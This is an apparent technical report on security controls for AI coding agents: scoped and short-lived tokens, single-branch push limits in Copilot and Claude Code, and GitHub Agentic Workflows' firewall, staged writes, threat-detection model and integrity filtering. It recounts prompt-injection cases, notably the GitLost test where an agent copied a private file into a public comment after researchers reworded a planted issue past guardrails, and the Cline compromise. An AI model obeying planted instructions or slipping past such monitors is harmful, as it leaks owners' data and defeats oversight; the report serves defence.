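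Limiting a token's scope doesn't stop an agent from writing bad code to a branch it is allowed to write to, and the developer can choose only from the permissions the service offers. Broad tokens are also convenient, because a developer can reuse one for every project and doesn't have to work out which missing permission made a command fail.

Short-lived tokens mainly limit the damage from theft. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security research, explains that automatic expiry shortens the time a leaked token is useful. This matters more in OpenHands, where commands run with the real token. The registry can supply short-lived tokens through a function that fetches a new one when needed. In Claude Code, a program in the sandbox can normally copy only the placeholder, so expiry is most useful when masking has failed or the token was in a file that nobody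 listed. Expiry does little to prevent mistakes, since an agent can delete a repository within seconds of receiving a new token.

Some researchers want the limits to follow each request. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a small program, about 160 lines long, that checks every tool call outside the model. When one agent passes work to another, the second receives a short-lived token that can't grant more permissions than the first agent's. In tests of four threats, including a stolen token and a hijacked agent, the attacks succeeded with an ordinary runtime but failed with the program in place. A hijacked agent could still use whatever permissions its own token carried, so someone has to choose them carefully.

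Ganesan would also tie each token to a key in the computer's secure hardware, so that a copied token wouldn't work on another machine. The user would sign a statement listing the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and an expiry date. The riskiest actions would need fresh approval. No full version of this design exists yet.

Yu and colleagues have built the core of a system that gives the agent even narrower access. The agent proposes one exact operation, the user approves it on a trusted device, and a separate program uses the secret for that operation alone, with only the result going back to the agent. The system adds less than a millisecond of computing time to each request, but the demand on the user's attention is a bigger drawback. If the user in the 2025 GitHub case had been asked to approve publishing private files in a public pull request, they could have stopped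 it by reading the request closely. But most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command when it appeared among routine ones, so a system like this probably needs to request approval only for the few operations that could do serious harm.

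## Limits on where an agent can push: GitHub Copilot cloud agent and Claude Code on the web

A token limited to one repository normally still lets its holder write to any unprotected branch there. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent and Claude Code on the web, which runs each session on a remote server, can each push to only one branch. GitHub also controls who may start Copilot, when its code may run in the CI pipeline and who may approve the result. These rules prevent the agent from changing the main code directly, but someone still has to judge whether its proposed changes are safe.

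### One issue, from assignment to merge

Suppose a member of the public opens a GitHub issue reporting that an application's password-reset links never expire, and one of the application's developers assigns the issue to Copilot. If the team has a business or enterprise plan, an administrator must already have enabled the agent. For individual subscribers, GitHub enables it by default.

Only people with write access to the repository can start the agent, so the stranger who reported the bug can't. According to GitHub, Copilot also never receives comments from people without write access. But when the developer assigns the issue to the agent, the agent receives the text the stranger wrote. GitHub removes hidden characters and HTML comments, which the developer wouldn't see on the page. Visible text still gets through, so the developer should read the whole issue before assigning it.

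Copilot can now start without an assignment. A listing published with GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity* describes automations that run whenever someone comments on an issue or pull request. Teams that use them should check whose comments can start the agent.

Copilot runs in a temporary environment with access only to the repository it is working on. According to GitHub, it can read secrets that someone has added for the agent, but not those the team keeps for its CI pipeline. It puts its changes on a new branch whose name begins with `copilot/` and can't push to any other. If a developer instead mentions Copilot on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch, so it could damage a colleague's unfinished work there. The team's branch rules apply to Copilot as they do to human developers.

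Before it finishes, Copilot runs the project's tests and security checks for common coding flaws, passwords and keys in the code, and new dependencies with known malware or serious vulnerabilities. Copilot code review, a separate product, also reviews the changes, and the agent tries to fix any problems found. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) notes that all of this is free and on by default. The checks should catch a password left in the code, but they could easily miss a fix that makes links expire after 24 days instead of 24 hours.

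Copilot then opens a draft pull request. It can't mark the draft as ready for review, approve it or merge it, so a person has to take those steps. Copilot responds to a reviewer's request for changes only when someone with write access mentions it by name. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) introduced this rule so that reviewers could discuss the code without the agent treating their remarks as commands.

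The CI pipeline also doesn't start until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, because the pipeline may have access to tokens and secrets. GitHub advises inspecting the changes before approving, especially any to the files that define the pipeline's jobs. Changed tests and build scripts need the same care, since the pipeline runs those too.

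Finally, if the repository requires approvals, approval from the developer who assigned the issue to Copilot doesn't count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. GitHub already prevents people from approving their own pull requests, but here the official author is Copilot. Without the extra rule, a developer could have Copilot write a change and then approve it without a colleague seeing it. In a repository that requires no approvals, the developer can presumably still merge the fix alone.

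The merged commits name Copilot as the author and the developer as co-author. They are also signed and link to the session log, so if the fix later causes problems, the team can see who asked for it and what the agent did.

### Why Copilot can't run `git push`

Copilot can't run `git push` itself. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says the agent's environment has read-only access to the repository. The agent prepares the changes, and GitHub's platform uploads them to the permitted branch.

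GitHub presents this as a limit on the agent's credentials and doesn't explain it further. The likely reason is that, besides uploading a fix, `git push` can delete a branch, overwrite its history or write to the main branch. An agent that runs the command needs a credential that allows the upload, and any other program in the environment could use that credential too. If the platform performs the push, the agent supplies only the content, and the platform chooses the repository and branch. A misled agent can still put bad code on its own branch, but it can't send the code anywhere else in the repository.

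Codex's read-only `.git` folder protects the history on the developer's own machine, while GitHub's rule protects the copy the whole team uses. GitHub Agentic Workflows similarly separates the agent from write access by staging the agent's proposed changes for another job to carry out.

### How Claude Code on the web handles a push

Claude Code on the web lets the agent run git without giving it the real GitHub token. Each session has its own virtual machine with a copy of the repository. Git on that machine uses a limited credential for Anthropic's proxy. When the agent pushes, the proxy checks the credential, the repository and the branch. If all three are correct, Anthropic attaches the real token and forwards the push to GitHub.

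Unlike the proxy in Claude Code's local sandbox, this proxy checks the git operation as well as the destination, so it can block a push to the main branch even though the agent is allowed to use GitHub. A malicious package might be able to use the limited credential during the session, but the same branch limit would apply.

According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the agent can push only to the session's current working branch. The proxy also adds the real token to requests from the agent's GitHub tools, but only for repositories attached to the session. This second limit would have protected the private repositories in the 2025 GitHub case, unless the user had attached them too.

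| | Copilot cloud agent | Claude Code on the web |
|---|---|---|
| What performs the push | GitHub's platform | Git in the virtual machine, through Anthropic's proxy |
| Where the agent can push | A new `copilot/` branch, or the branch of a pull request on which someone mentioned it | The session's working branch |
| Repositories within reach | The one it is working in | Those attached to the session |
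| Usual next step | Copilot opens a draft pull request | The user reviews the branch and creates a pull request |
| CI pipeline | Waits for a person's approval by default | No hold described by Anthropic |

The branch check applies only to pushes. Anthropic states that pull request operations work normally, and it describes no rule against the agent merging a pull request. A team that wants a second person to approve every merge should require that in GitHub's branch rules. The real token belongs to the user, so GitHub presumably starts the CI pipeline as if the user had pushed the code.

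Once a pull request is open, an optional feature called auto-fix lets Claude watch for failed checks and review comments and push a fix if it is confident of one. Claude may also reply to comments through the user's GitHub account, with a label showing that Claude Code wrote the reply. Anthropic warns that these replies can trigger automation that some teams use to deploy software when a certain comment appears, and suggests turning auto-fix off in those repositories. Its description of auto-fix doesn't mention a filter like GitHub's, which keeps the agent from seeing comments written by people without write access.

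Turning off the session's network access doesn't turn off the GitHub proxy, so the agent can still push. In a public repository, anyone can read the branch, so a misled agent could leak a password by committing it. Copilot has the same weakness, although its secret scanning may catch known types of key. Claude Code can still contact Anthropic's servers with network access off, and Anthropic acknowledges that data could leave that way.

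Anthropic advises against putting credentials in a session's environment variables. Its November 2026 documentation describes a newer option called network secrets, which keeps keys outside the virtual machine and adds them to matching requests after those requests leave it. Self-hosted sessions, which run on a company's own servers, have neither this option nor the protection for GitHub tokens. The company has to supply the git credentials and isolate the sessions itself.

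### What the branch rules leave to reviewers

A branch limit stops an agent from changing the main code directly, whether by mistake or because an attacker has misled it. Where a repository requires approvals, the ban on merging and the rule about the requester's approval prevent either the agent or the person directing it from accepting the change alone. None of these rules depends on the quality of the code, so the fix for the password-reset links could weaken another login check and still arrive on the right branch, pass the tests and get a colleague's approval.

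A developer reviewing a change may download the branch and run its tests on a laptop without a sandbox. GitHub's hold on the pipeline doesn't protect the laptop, so it's safer to read the change before running it.

The number of agent-written changes makes careful review harder. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same period.

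### How well people review agents' changes

Many agent-written pull requests have no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and humans in the same repositories. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, a slightly higher share than for the humans', but the two groups differed in who reviewed them.

| Reviewers | Agents' reviewed pull requests | Humans' reviewed pull requests |
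|---|---|---|
| AI agents only | 58% | 53% |
| AI agents and people | 34% | 22% |
| People only | 8% | 25% |

Together, these figures mean a person visibly took part in reviewing only about 30% of all the agents' pull requests. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a similar result, with no human review on record for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. Some maintainers read code without leaving a comment, so the true rate of human review is probably higher. People took part in 47% of the reviews of human-written code, compared with 42% for the agents' code, so much of the problem isn't specific to agents.

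When people commented on an agent's pull request, about 26% of their comments were instructions to an agent, compared with less than 2% on human-written pull requests. A reviewer who spends the review directing the agent is helping to write the change and so is less likely to judge it independently, though they may still have read the code closely.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports more encouraging evidence from public GitHub projects. The share of agents' pull requests that went unreviewed fell steadily over the period studied, though it remained higher than for human-written ones. Projects also seemed to choose which changes to check. Among projects that merged some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactorings (which reorganize code without altering what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written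 changes, the rate varied only from 8% to 14%.

The study attributes this to projects skipping the changes they consider less risky. Skipping them makes sense if the main worry is a bug in the finished product, but it's a poor rule for security. Tests run in the CI pipeline, sometimes alongside credentials, so a malicious test can do harm even if it never ships.

Agents' pull requests also had a shorter median time to merge in every month of the study. This could mean that reviewers looked less closely or that agents had simpler tasks. But people who do engage with agents' code seem to spend more effort on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code, possibly because they took more care or because the code needed more correction.

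*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that reviewer engagement had the strongest correlation with whether an agent's pull request was merged. Pull requests with larger changes or force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history, were less likely to be merged. Engagement may help agents produce acceptable code, but reviewers may also spend more time on changes they already expect to accept.

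These figures show how often and how long people review agents' code, but not how many faults they catch. Later corrections are only indirect evidence of that. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites research which found that developers modified agents' code less often than human-written code, but that more of the modifications were corrections, so at least some faults evidently get past review. There's also reason to expect reviewers to tire, as Anthropic's paid testers seemed to do with permission prompts.

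### When Copilot does the reviewing

Copilot code review can take over some of this work. By default, it only leaves comments, which don't count as approvals. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let it give approvals that count toward a repository's required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is still in preview. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and GitHub cancels the approval if anyone pushes new commits.

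A few days before that launch, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced that the tool could automatically review pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. Neither announcement rules out combining the two features. If GitHub permits that, one Copilot product could supply a required approval for code that another wrote. Teams that rely on required approvals to guarantee a second human opinion should leave Copilot's approvals off for such changes.

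The reviewer also takes some of its instructions from the branch under review. GitHub says this lets developers test new instructions before merging them. But a misled agent could also change the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request as its code. Teams can guard against this with a CODEOWNERS file, which lists the people responsible for particular files, and a rule that those people must approve changes to them. GitHub recommends this for files that configure Copilot and MCP servers.

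GitHub says Copilot can also watch a pull request and fix whatever prevents it from merging, such as a failed pipeline job or a conflict with newer code, through a feature called Agent Merge. This saves time but gives people less reason to look at the code before they accept it.

### Copilot's firewall and its gaps

A firewall limits where Copilot can send data. By default, it allows the addresses Copilot needs to interact with GitHub and a recommended list of addresses for downloading software. The list covers package registries for a dozen programming languages, common container registries and the software sources for popular Linux systems.

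When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request that lists the address and the command that tried to reach it. This helps reviewers because an attempt to contact an unfamiliar address may mean that planted text misled the agent.

Administrators can allow access to a whole domain, including its subdomains, or to only part of a site. For example, a company could let Copilot download packages for one project from its internal registry without giving it access to the rest of the registry. Claude Code's local proxy can't allow access to only part of a site.

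The firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. GitHub documents that the firewall does not cover MCP servers. If an MCP server can contact other websites, a misled agent may be able to use it to send out the company's code, so each server needs its own limits.

Setup steps, which prepare the environment before the agent starts, are outside the firewall too, so a malicious package's install script can contact any address, as it can during setup in Codex cloud. These steps also have a GitHub token. Developers can choose its permissions in the setup file, and GitHub advises granting as few as possible. If the token can write to the repository, a malicious package could use it, and the agent's single-branch limit would not apply.

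GitHub also warns that the firewall works only within the GitHub Actions environment and that a sophisticated attack may bypass it. Copilot sessions can now run in a newer cloud sandbox instead of GitHub Actions. GitHub says these sandboxes share the cloud agent's policies, but this leaves it unclear whether the firewall works there. A company that depends on the firewall should test it in the new sandbox before moving its agents.

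### What administrators can turn off

Several of Copilot's safeguards are optional, and the administrator of a single repository can turn off some of the most important ones.

| Safeguard | Default in late 2026 | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | On | Organization owners, or repository administrators if the organization lets them decide |
| Limit to the recommended addresses | On, but repository administrators can add others | Organization owners can forbid additions |
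| Security checks and Copilot's review of the agent's code | On | Repository administrators |
| Human approval before CI workflows run | Required | Repository administrators |
| No Copilot approvals that count toward merging | In force | Enterprise, organization and repository administrators |

GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced central control over the firewall in April. By default, each repository still uses its own firewall setting, so an organization that wants the firewall on everywhere has to enforce it through the new settings.

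GitHub's settings for the agent have no option to turn off the single-branch limit or the ban on merging. But turning off the required approval for CI workflows can undermine both. GitHub added that option in March 2026 because waiting for approval delays the test results that developers and Copilot need. The workflows may have their own token that can write to the repository, and GitHub warns that without approval, unreviewed code from Copilot could gain that access or read the workflows' secrets. A team that wants faster tests could reduce this risk by first removing secrets and write permissions from the jobs that run on Copilot's pull requests.

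## GitHub Agentic Workflows: adding agents to a CI system built for fixed scripts

GitHub holds back the CI pipeline on Copilot's pull requests because unreviewed code could misuse the pipeline's credentials. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent runs inside the pipeline. Teams use Agentic Workflows for recurring jobs that take some judgment, such as sorting new issues, working out why a build failed or updating documentation. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub released the tool for every repository on github.com on October 28, 2026, after previews in February and June.

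A developer describes the job in plain English in a text file, with a header listing the tools, permissions and network addresses the agent may use. According to GitHub's (2026) announcement of the public preview, a compiler turns this file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow. GitHub's FAQ says that changes to the header take effect only when the developer recompiles the file, while the agent loads the plain-English part fresh on each run. Rewording the instructions can therefore change what the agent tries to do without changing the tools, permissions or network addresses available to it.

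### One trust domain for a whole job

A GitHub Actions job is a series of steps, such as downloading the code, installing packages and running tests. The steps normally run one after another on the same virtual machine, called a runner. By default, they share a single trust domain, meaning all their processes can reach the same files, credentials and network. GitHub's *Under the hood*, an engineering post on the design of Agentic Workflows, explains that login tokens sit in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the runner can see.

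This arrangement suits fixed scripts. One step can install a compiler for the next to use, and a step that publishes a package can use the login that an earlier step saved, so nobody has to list what each step needs. The author writes every command in advance, and a colleague can review them before they run. The ability to send a token to an unfamiliar address hardly matters if none of the commands does so.

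Fixed scripts have never been entirely safe. Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, warned of an automated campaign that was scanning public repositories for insecure workflows, running attackers' code in them and stealing credentials.

Nobody can read an agent's commands in advance, and those commands depend partly on text from strangers. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in CI pipelines, points out that the agent also inherits the workflow's privileges, including a repository token, a shell and the ability to post comments that every contributor can see. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

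Microsoft (2026) reported a flaw in Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's agent in GitHub Actions. An attacker who could influence the agent might have steered its file-reading tool toward sensitive files on the runner. The Cline compromise also involved an agent with broad tool access in an ordinary pipeline.

### GitHub's threat model

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels, and misuse the channels it has. The controls are the same whether this behavior comes from planted text, a bug or the agent's persistence in finishing its task.

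The threat model in GitHub's technical documentation, *Security Architecture*, also covers an attacker who controls an entire container and can run any code in it. It assumes that the hardware and encryption are sound, and it excludes side channels and covert channels, which leak information indirectly, for example through timing. It would presumably also exclude a misled agent that hid private information in the wording of a harmless-looking comment.

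### Three layers

GitHub arranges its controls in three layers, so that each limits the damage if the one above it fails. The top one, the planning layer, divides a run into stages and sets which parts are active in each stage, what permissions they have and what data they may pass on. If it fails because an author allows too many changes or because one of its checks has a bug, the layer below still keeps write tokens out of the agent's container and restricts which addresses the agent can contact.

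That middle layer, configuration, determines which containers start, how they connect and which tokens each one receives. Its main weakness is that a setting can permit too much. If an author gives a tool a token for every repository in the company, the bottom layer will still keep the containers apart and send their traffic through the firewall, but it will also deliver the overly broad token.

The compiler tries to catch such mistakes before a workflow runs. It rejects invalid settings and pins each outside component to an exact version. In strict mode, which is on by default, it refuses to give the agent write permissions or let it contact a whole family of domains through a wildcard. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover write permissions an author grants directly or custom jobs an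 author adds.

The compiler also stores a fingerprint of the header, which the workflow checks before running to detect changes made after compilation. This check doesn't protect against someone who can change the repository and recompile the file. GitHub relies on branch protection and code review to prevent that.

The bottom layer, which GitHub calls the substrate, consists of the runner's virtual machine, its kernel, the container software and three trusted containers: a firewall and two go-betweens that hold credentials. GitHub says this layer's guarantees hold even if an attacker takes over the agent's container completely. A flaw in the kernel, the container software or one of the trusted containers could break those guarantees, and the protections in the upper layers might then fail too. MicroVMs reduce the risk from a kernel flaw, and Rojas reports that the general release added an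 option to run agents in them.

### How the agent works without secrets

GitHub wanted the agent to have no access to secrets. The agent runs in its own container on a private network, and its web traffic must pass through a firewall that allows only listed domains. Before the agent starts, the firewall software sets up these network rules and then drops the privileges needed to change them.

The agent still needs a paid account with a model provider. A proxy in a separate container holds that account's token and adds it to the agent's requests. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced in June that teams no longer have to store a long-lived personal token for the workflow to use.

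GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't check which program in the agent's container is making a request. A malicious package running there couldn't copy the token but could presumably use the model at the team's expense. GitHub's default spending cap of 1,000 AI credits ($10) per run should limit the loss.

A third container, the MCP gateway, holds the tokens for the agent's tools. The gateway starts each MCP server in its own container and forwards the agent's requests. The workflow's author can list which of a server's functions the agent may use. The agent reads issues and code through GitHub's MCP server, which has a token but offers only read functions. Like the vaults and placeholders in other products, this setup keeps the token secret but does not reduce its permissions.

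The claim of zero secrets also needs qualifying. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October, prohibits the agent only from holding tokens with write access, and its diagram gives the agent a read-only token. This matters little in a public repository, where anyone can read the code, but a thief could use the token to read a private repository's code until the token expired.

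### What the agent can see of the runner

Coding agents need compilers, interpreters and other tools, which Actions has usually already installed on the runner. GitHub gives the agent a restricted view of the runner's files so that it can use these tools. Installing them again inside the agent's container would have meant repeating much of the setup and opening the firewall to more addresses.

GitHub has described the agent's view of the file system in two ways. According to the engineering post, the agent has read-only access to the runner's whole file system, with some folders replaced by empty ones. According to the technical documentation, it has read-only access to selected system folders and can also write to the home and temporary folders. As with Codex's setup scripts, a setup step could leave a password in the home folder for the agent to find, unless GitHub hides that file.

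The agent can also write to the project's folder, where a process with a GitHub token later runs git to save and push the changes. The specification warns that a misled agent could leave git settings there that point this process to the wrong folder or make it run another program. GitHub mainly defends against this by reading only one git setting while finding the right folder and by checking the repository against the author's list of permitted repositories before pushing. GitHub accepts that the agent might still get the wrong folder's contents pushed to a permitted repository.

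The specification assigns this token to the server that records the agent's requests, but according to another passage, that server has no access to GitHub's API. It is therefore hard to tell from the document exactly where the token is while the agent is running.

### Five pull requests with a limit of three

GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes how an agent can get changes made without a write token. The agent only requests the changes, and separate jobs with limited permissions carry them out. Similarly, GitHub performs pushes on behalf of Copilot cloud agent.

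Suppose a team has an agent that looks for outdated documentation every night, and the header limits it to three pull requests per run. The compiler creates a tool that lets the agent request a pull request, and a separate job that has permission to open one. One night, the agent finds five pages to correct and calls the tool five times. Each time, the tool's server checks that the request has the required parts, such as a title and a description, adds it to a file, and sends the agent a success message, though no pull request exists yet.

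After the agent finishes, the workflow searches the agent's output for the exact values of known secrets and masks any it finds. It then uploads the five requests to GitHub's storage for workflow files, which is the only way they can reach the job with write access. A second model checks the requests for threats. If it finds none, the job with write access downloads them and runs a series of checks on them.

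| Step | What the job does | If there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the form of each request | Rejects the request |
| 2 | Counts the requests of each type | Rejects the entire batch |
| 3 | Cleans the text of dangerous content | Rejects the request if it can't make the text safe |
| 4 | Compares links with the allowed domains, if the author has listed any | Removes the link |
| 5 | Checks that a request for another repository is on the author's list | Rejects the request |
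| 6 | Fills in references to items that didn't exist when the agent ran | Rejects the request |
| 7 | Makes the change on GitHub | Returns an error |

The five requests pass the first step and fail the second. Under the specification's rule, "Reject entire batch", the team gets no pull requests. GitHub's engineering post describes restricting an agent to "at most three pull requests", which might lead a reader to expect the job to open the first three and drop the other two.

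As a general principle, GitHub rejects a faulty operation instead of continuing with weaker protection. This makes sense if the agent has been misled, since its first three requests are no more trustworthy than its last two. But in this example the agent was right about all five pages, and the team loses a night's work. The workflow's author could raise the limit or tell the agent to pick the three most important pages.

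The scope of the word "batch" is less clear. The specification's formal version of the rule rejects only requests of the type that went over its limit, so a comment the agent requested in the same run might still go through.

If the agent had made three requests, the job would have continued to the later checks, where a problem with one request doesn't affect the others. If one of the three named a repository that the author hadn't listed, the job would reject it and open pull requests for the other two. Each new pull request includes a note linking to the run that produced it. An author can also run a workflow in a preview mode that shows the changes without making them.

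The planning layer also keeps workflows from triggering each other in an endless loop. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* explains that an issue or comment created through this layer doesn't start other workflows. A workflow author can let the agent start another workflow, with a default limit of one per run.

None of these checks can verify that the corrections to the documentation are right. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may produce content that looks legitimate and stays within every limit but is inappropriate. The specification rates the effectiveness of most of its protections as "high" or "medium" but gives no test results to support the ratings.

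### A second model looks for threats

The model that examines the requests runs in a separate job with no permission to write. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the model receives the agent's requests, its changes to the code and the workflow's original instructions. It checks them for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, and outputs true or false for each. A single "true" stops the workflow before anything changes on GitHub. The workflow also stops if the check itself fails, for example because of a network error.

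By default, the second model is the same one that did the work, with different instructions. It can still catch problems because it has a narrower task and can compare the results with what the workflow's author asked for. But the two are likely to miss some of the same problems, and the second may be reading material that a misled agent wrote. Authors can choose a different model, add conventional scanners that look for passwords and insecure code, or turn detection off with one setting.

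OpenAI published refusal rates for the model that reviews Codex's requests. GitHub's documentation gives no such figures for threat detection, so readers can't judge how many attacks it catches or how often it stops harmless work. GitHub lists false positives as a known problem and suggests refining the instructions when they occur.

According to Rojas, a team that doesn't want to depend on a model here can require a person's approval before any writing job runs. The specification describes manual approval as a bottleneck that defeats the purpose of automation. Anthropic's tests with permission prompts are another reason to use it sparingly.

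### Filtering what the agent reads

GitHub also uses integrity filtering to limit which issues, comments and code the agent sees, based on who wrote them and whether a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, has endorsed them. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub Next, the research group that started Agentic Workflows, explains why the filter ignores wording instead of trying to spot malicious text. Attackers can rephrase their instructions, split them between fields or surround them with harmless material, and a text filter strict enough to catch everything would block too much.

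| Level | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch |
| Approved | Content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators, and everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from anonymous users and new users with no history |
| Blocked | Content from users the team has blocked |

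The author chooses a minimum level, which defaults to "approved" in public repositories. The MCP gateway removes content below that level from the results before they reach the model, so the agent can't follow instructions in a stranger's comment if the gateway has removed it.

The design comes from decentralized information flow control, an established method for tracking data in a computer system. One component, which GitHub Next calls a guard, contains the GitHub-specific logic and labels each item with its level of trust. A second component enforces the rules by comparing the labels with the agent's minimum, and it works the same way whatever the labels mean. GitHub Next can therefore add a guard for another service, such as the issue tracker Jira, without changing the second component.

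Maintainers can adjust the level of a single item. If a stranger reports a real bug, a maintainer can raise the report to "approved" by adding a label or a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down from a maintainer overrides both, and blocking a user overrides everything. GitHub Next doesn't explain what happens if the stranger edits the report after a maintainer approves it.

The default setting doesn't suit every job. An agent that sorts new issues has to read text from outsiders, so GitHub Next suggests the "unapproved" level for it, which keeps out only anonymous and brand-new users. Such an agent will sometimes read planted instructions. Private repositories have a different gap, because everything in them counts as approved, including a customer's email that an employee has pasted into an issue.

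The filter covers what the agent looks up through GitHub's tools. Text from the issue or comment that starts a workflow goes through a separate cleaning step, which disables user mentions, converts web page code to plain text and removes links to untrusted sites. This step would not remove an instruction in ordinary English. The workflow checks the role of the person who triggered it before the agent starts, but that person may not have written the text, for example when a maintainer assigns an issue written by a stranger.

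### Fixed rules and model judgments

Most of these controls apply fixed rules, so the same input always produces the same result and clever wording can't change it. The main exceptions are threat detection and the agent's own ability to recognize planted instructions.

| Control | Basis for the decision | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | List of domains | A listed site accepts uploads from anyone |
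| Write limits | Permissions and numbers in the header | The harmful change is a permitted one |
| Integrity filtering | Author's role and maintainers' endorsements | An attacker takes over a maintainer's account |
| Secret masking | Exact match with a known secret | The agent has altered the secret, or nobody registered it |
| Threat detection | A model's judgment | The model misses an attack or blocks harmless work |

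How well a fixed rule works depends on the choices behind it. Unlike the rules in the table, a model can detect that a request makes no sense in context, but an attacker can keep trying until the model makes a mistake. GitHub sensibly uses the rules first to restrict what the agent can do, then has the model check what the rules allow.

### The costs GitHub acknowledges

GitHub describes withholding secrets from an agent as a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility". Many coding agents expect full access to the machine and stop working in a simple container, so GitHub had to build the restricted view of the runner's files. A workflow's author can also misconfigure any of the containers, lists and limits.

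Threat detection adds another model run to every job that proposes changes, and large code changes can make the detection run time out. GitHub suggests longer time limits or smaller pull requests. The agent's own step stops after 20 minutes by default, so tasks that take longer need a higher limit.

Because the workflow holds back the agent's changes until the end, the agent has stopped by the time its pull request exists. It can't see a failed test or a rejected request and correct the problem in the same run.

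GitHub relies partly on logs to deal with whatever the other controls miss. The firewall records the addresses the agent contacts, the proxy records the agent's requests to the model, and the gateway records its tool use. After an incident, a team can use these logs to work out what happened.

### The GitLost test

Most of the evidence for this design is GitHub's own account, and the main outside test was less favorable. In *GitLost*, Levi describes how researchers at the security company Noma got an agent to publish a file from a private repository in July 2026 or earlier. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The agent could read the issue, reply with a comment, and read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository and worded it as a routine business request. The agent followed the request and copied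 the private file's contents into a public comment.

Several controls could have worked as designed without preventing this. The agent didn't need a write token, because it was allowed to request a comment, and a single comment would be within most limits. The file wasn't a password, so secret masking wouldn't have removed it, and the data left through GitHub itself, so the firewall didn't stop it. Levi reports that GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak, but that the researchers got past them by varying the wording until the model complied, which is a typical weakness of controls that depend on a model's judgment.

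SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treats the problem as a flaw in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) puts more weight on the workflow's configuration. Both views are partly right. As in the 2025 GitHub case, a narrower token would have prevented the leak, and the workflow's author could have chosen one. But GitHub's threat model assumes that agents will misuse the channels they have, so the product should make it hard to accidentally give an agent both access to private code and a way to post publicly.

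The leak is easier to prevent than the model's tendency to follow planted instructions. A system that tracked where the file came from could have blocked the agent from posting it in public, whatever the agent's reasons. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* relays Noma's view that the flaw can't be fixed in code, which is true of the model's tendency to follow such instructions.

GitHub has been working on such a system. In its post on integrity filtering, GitHub Next said that the software already labeled data from private repositories but didn't yet stop it from reaching the wrong place. The October specification describes a default rule against sending private data to public repositories or public logs. In strict mode, the compiler prevents an author from turning the rule off.

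The specification applies the rule to "private workflows" but doesn't make clear whether this includes a workflow in a public repository that can read private repositories, as in Noma's test. GitHub presents no outside test of the new rule. Until there is one, it is safer to give any agent that reads strangers' issues a token limited to the repository where those issues are posted.

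## The Cline compromise: an agent with broad tools in an ordinary CI pipeline

The developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, gave their issue-sorting agent a token of this kind, which let it read the project's code and write to its issues but not change the code. Someone still published an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool in February 2026. The agent ran in an ordinary GitHub Actions pipeline, without the separate containers and staged writes of GitHub Agentic Workflows. A misled agent could use that pipeline to get around the token's limits.

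### Eight weeks from the new workflow to the unauthorized release

Most of the dates below come from Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026). *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), by the security researcher who found the flaw, is the source for the private reports and the correspondence. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), an outside investigation, is the source for the events of January 28.

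| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds a workflow in which Claude sorts new GitHub issues |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email |
| January 8 to February 7 | Khan tries three more times and gets nothing back but a ticket number |
| January 28 (UTC) | An unknown user opens an issue that contains planted instructions |
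| February 9 | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes |
| February 10 | Someone tells Khan anonymously that they hold working Cline credentials |
| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| February 17, 3:26 a.m. Pacific | Version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool appears on npm without Cline's permission |
| February 17, 11:23 a.m. Pacific | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |

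Cline says the exposure lasted about eight hours, which fits these times. The official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), lists the end of the exposure as 11:30, when Cline deprecated the bad version.

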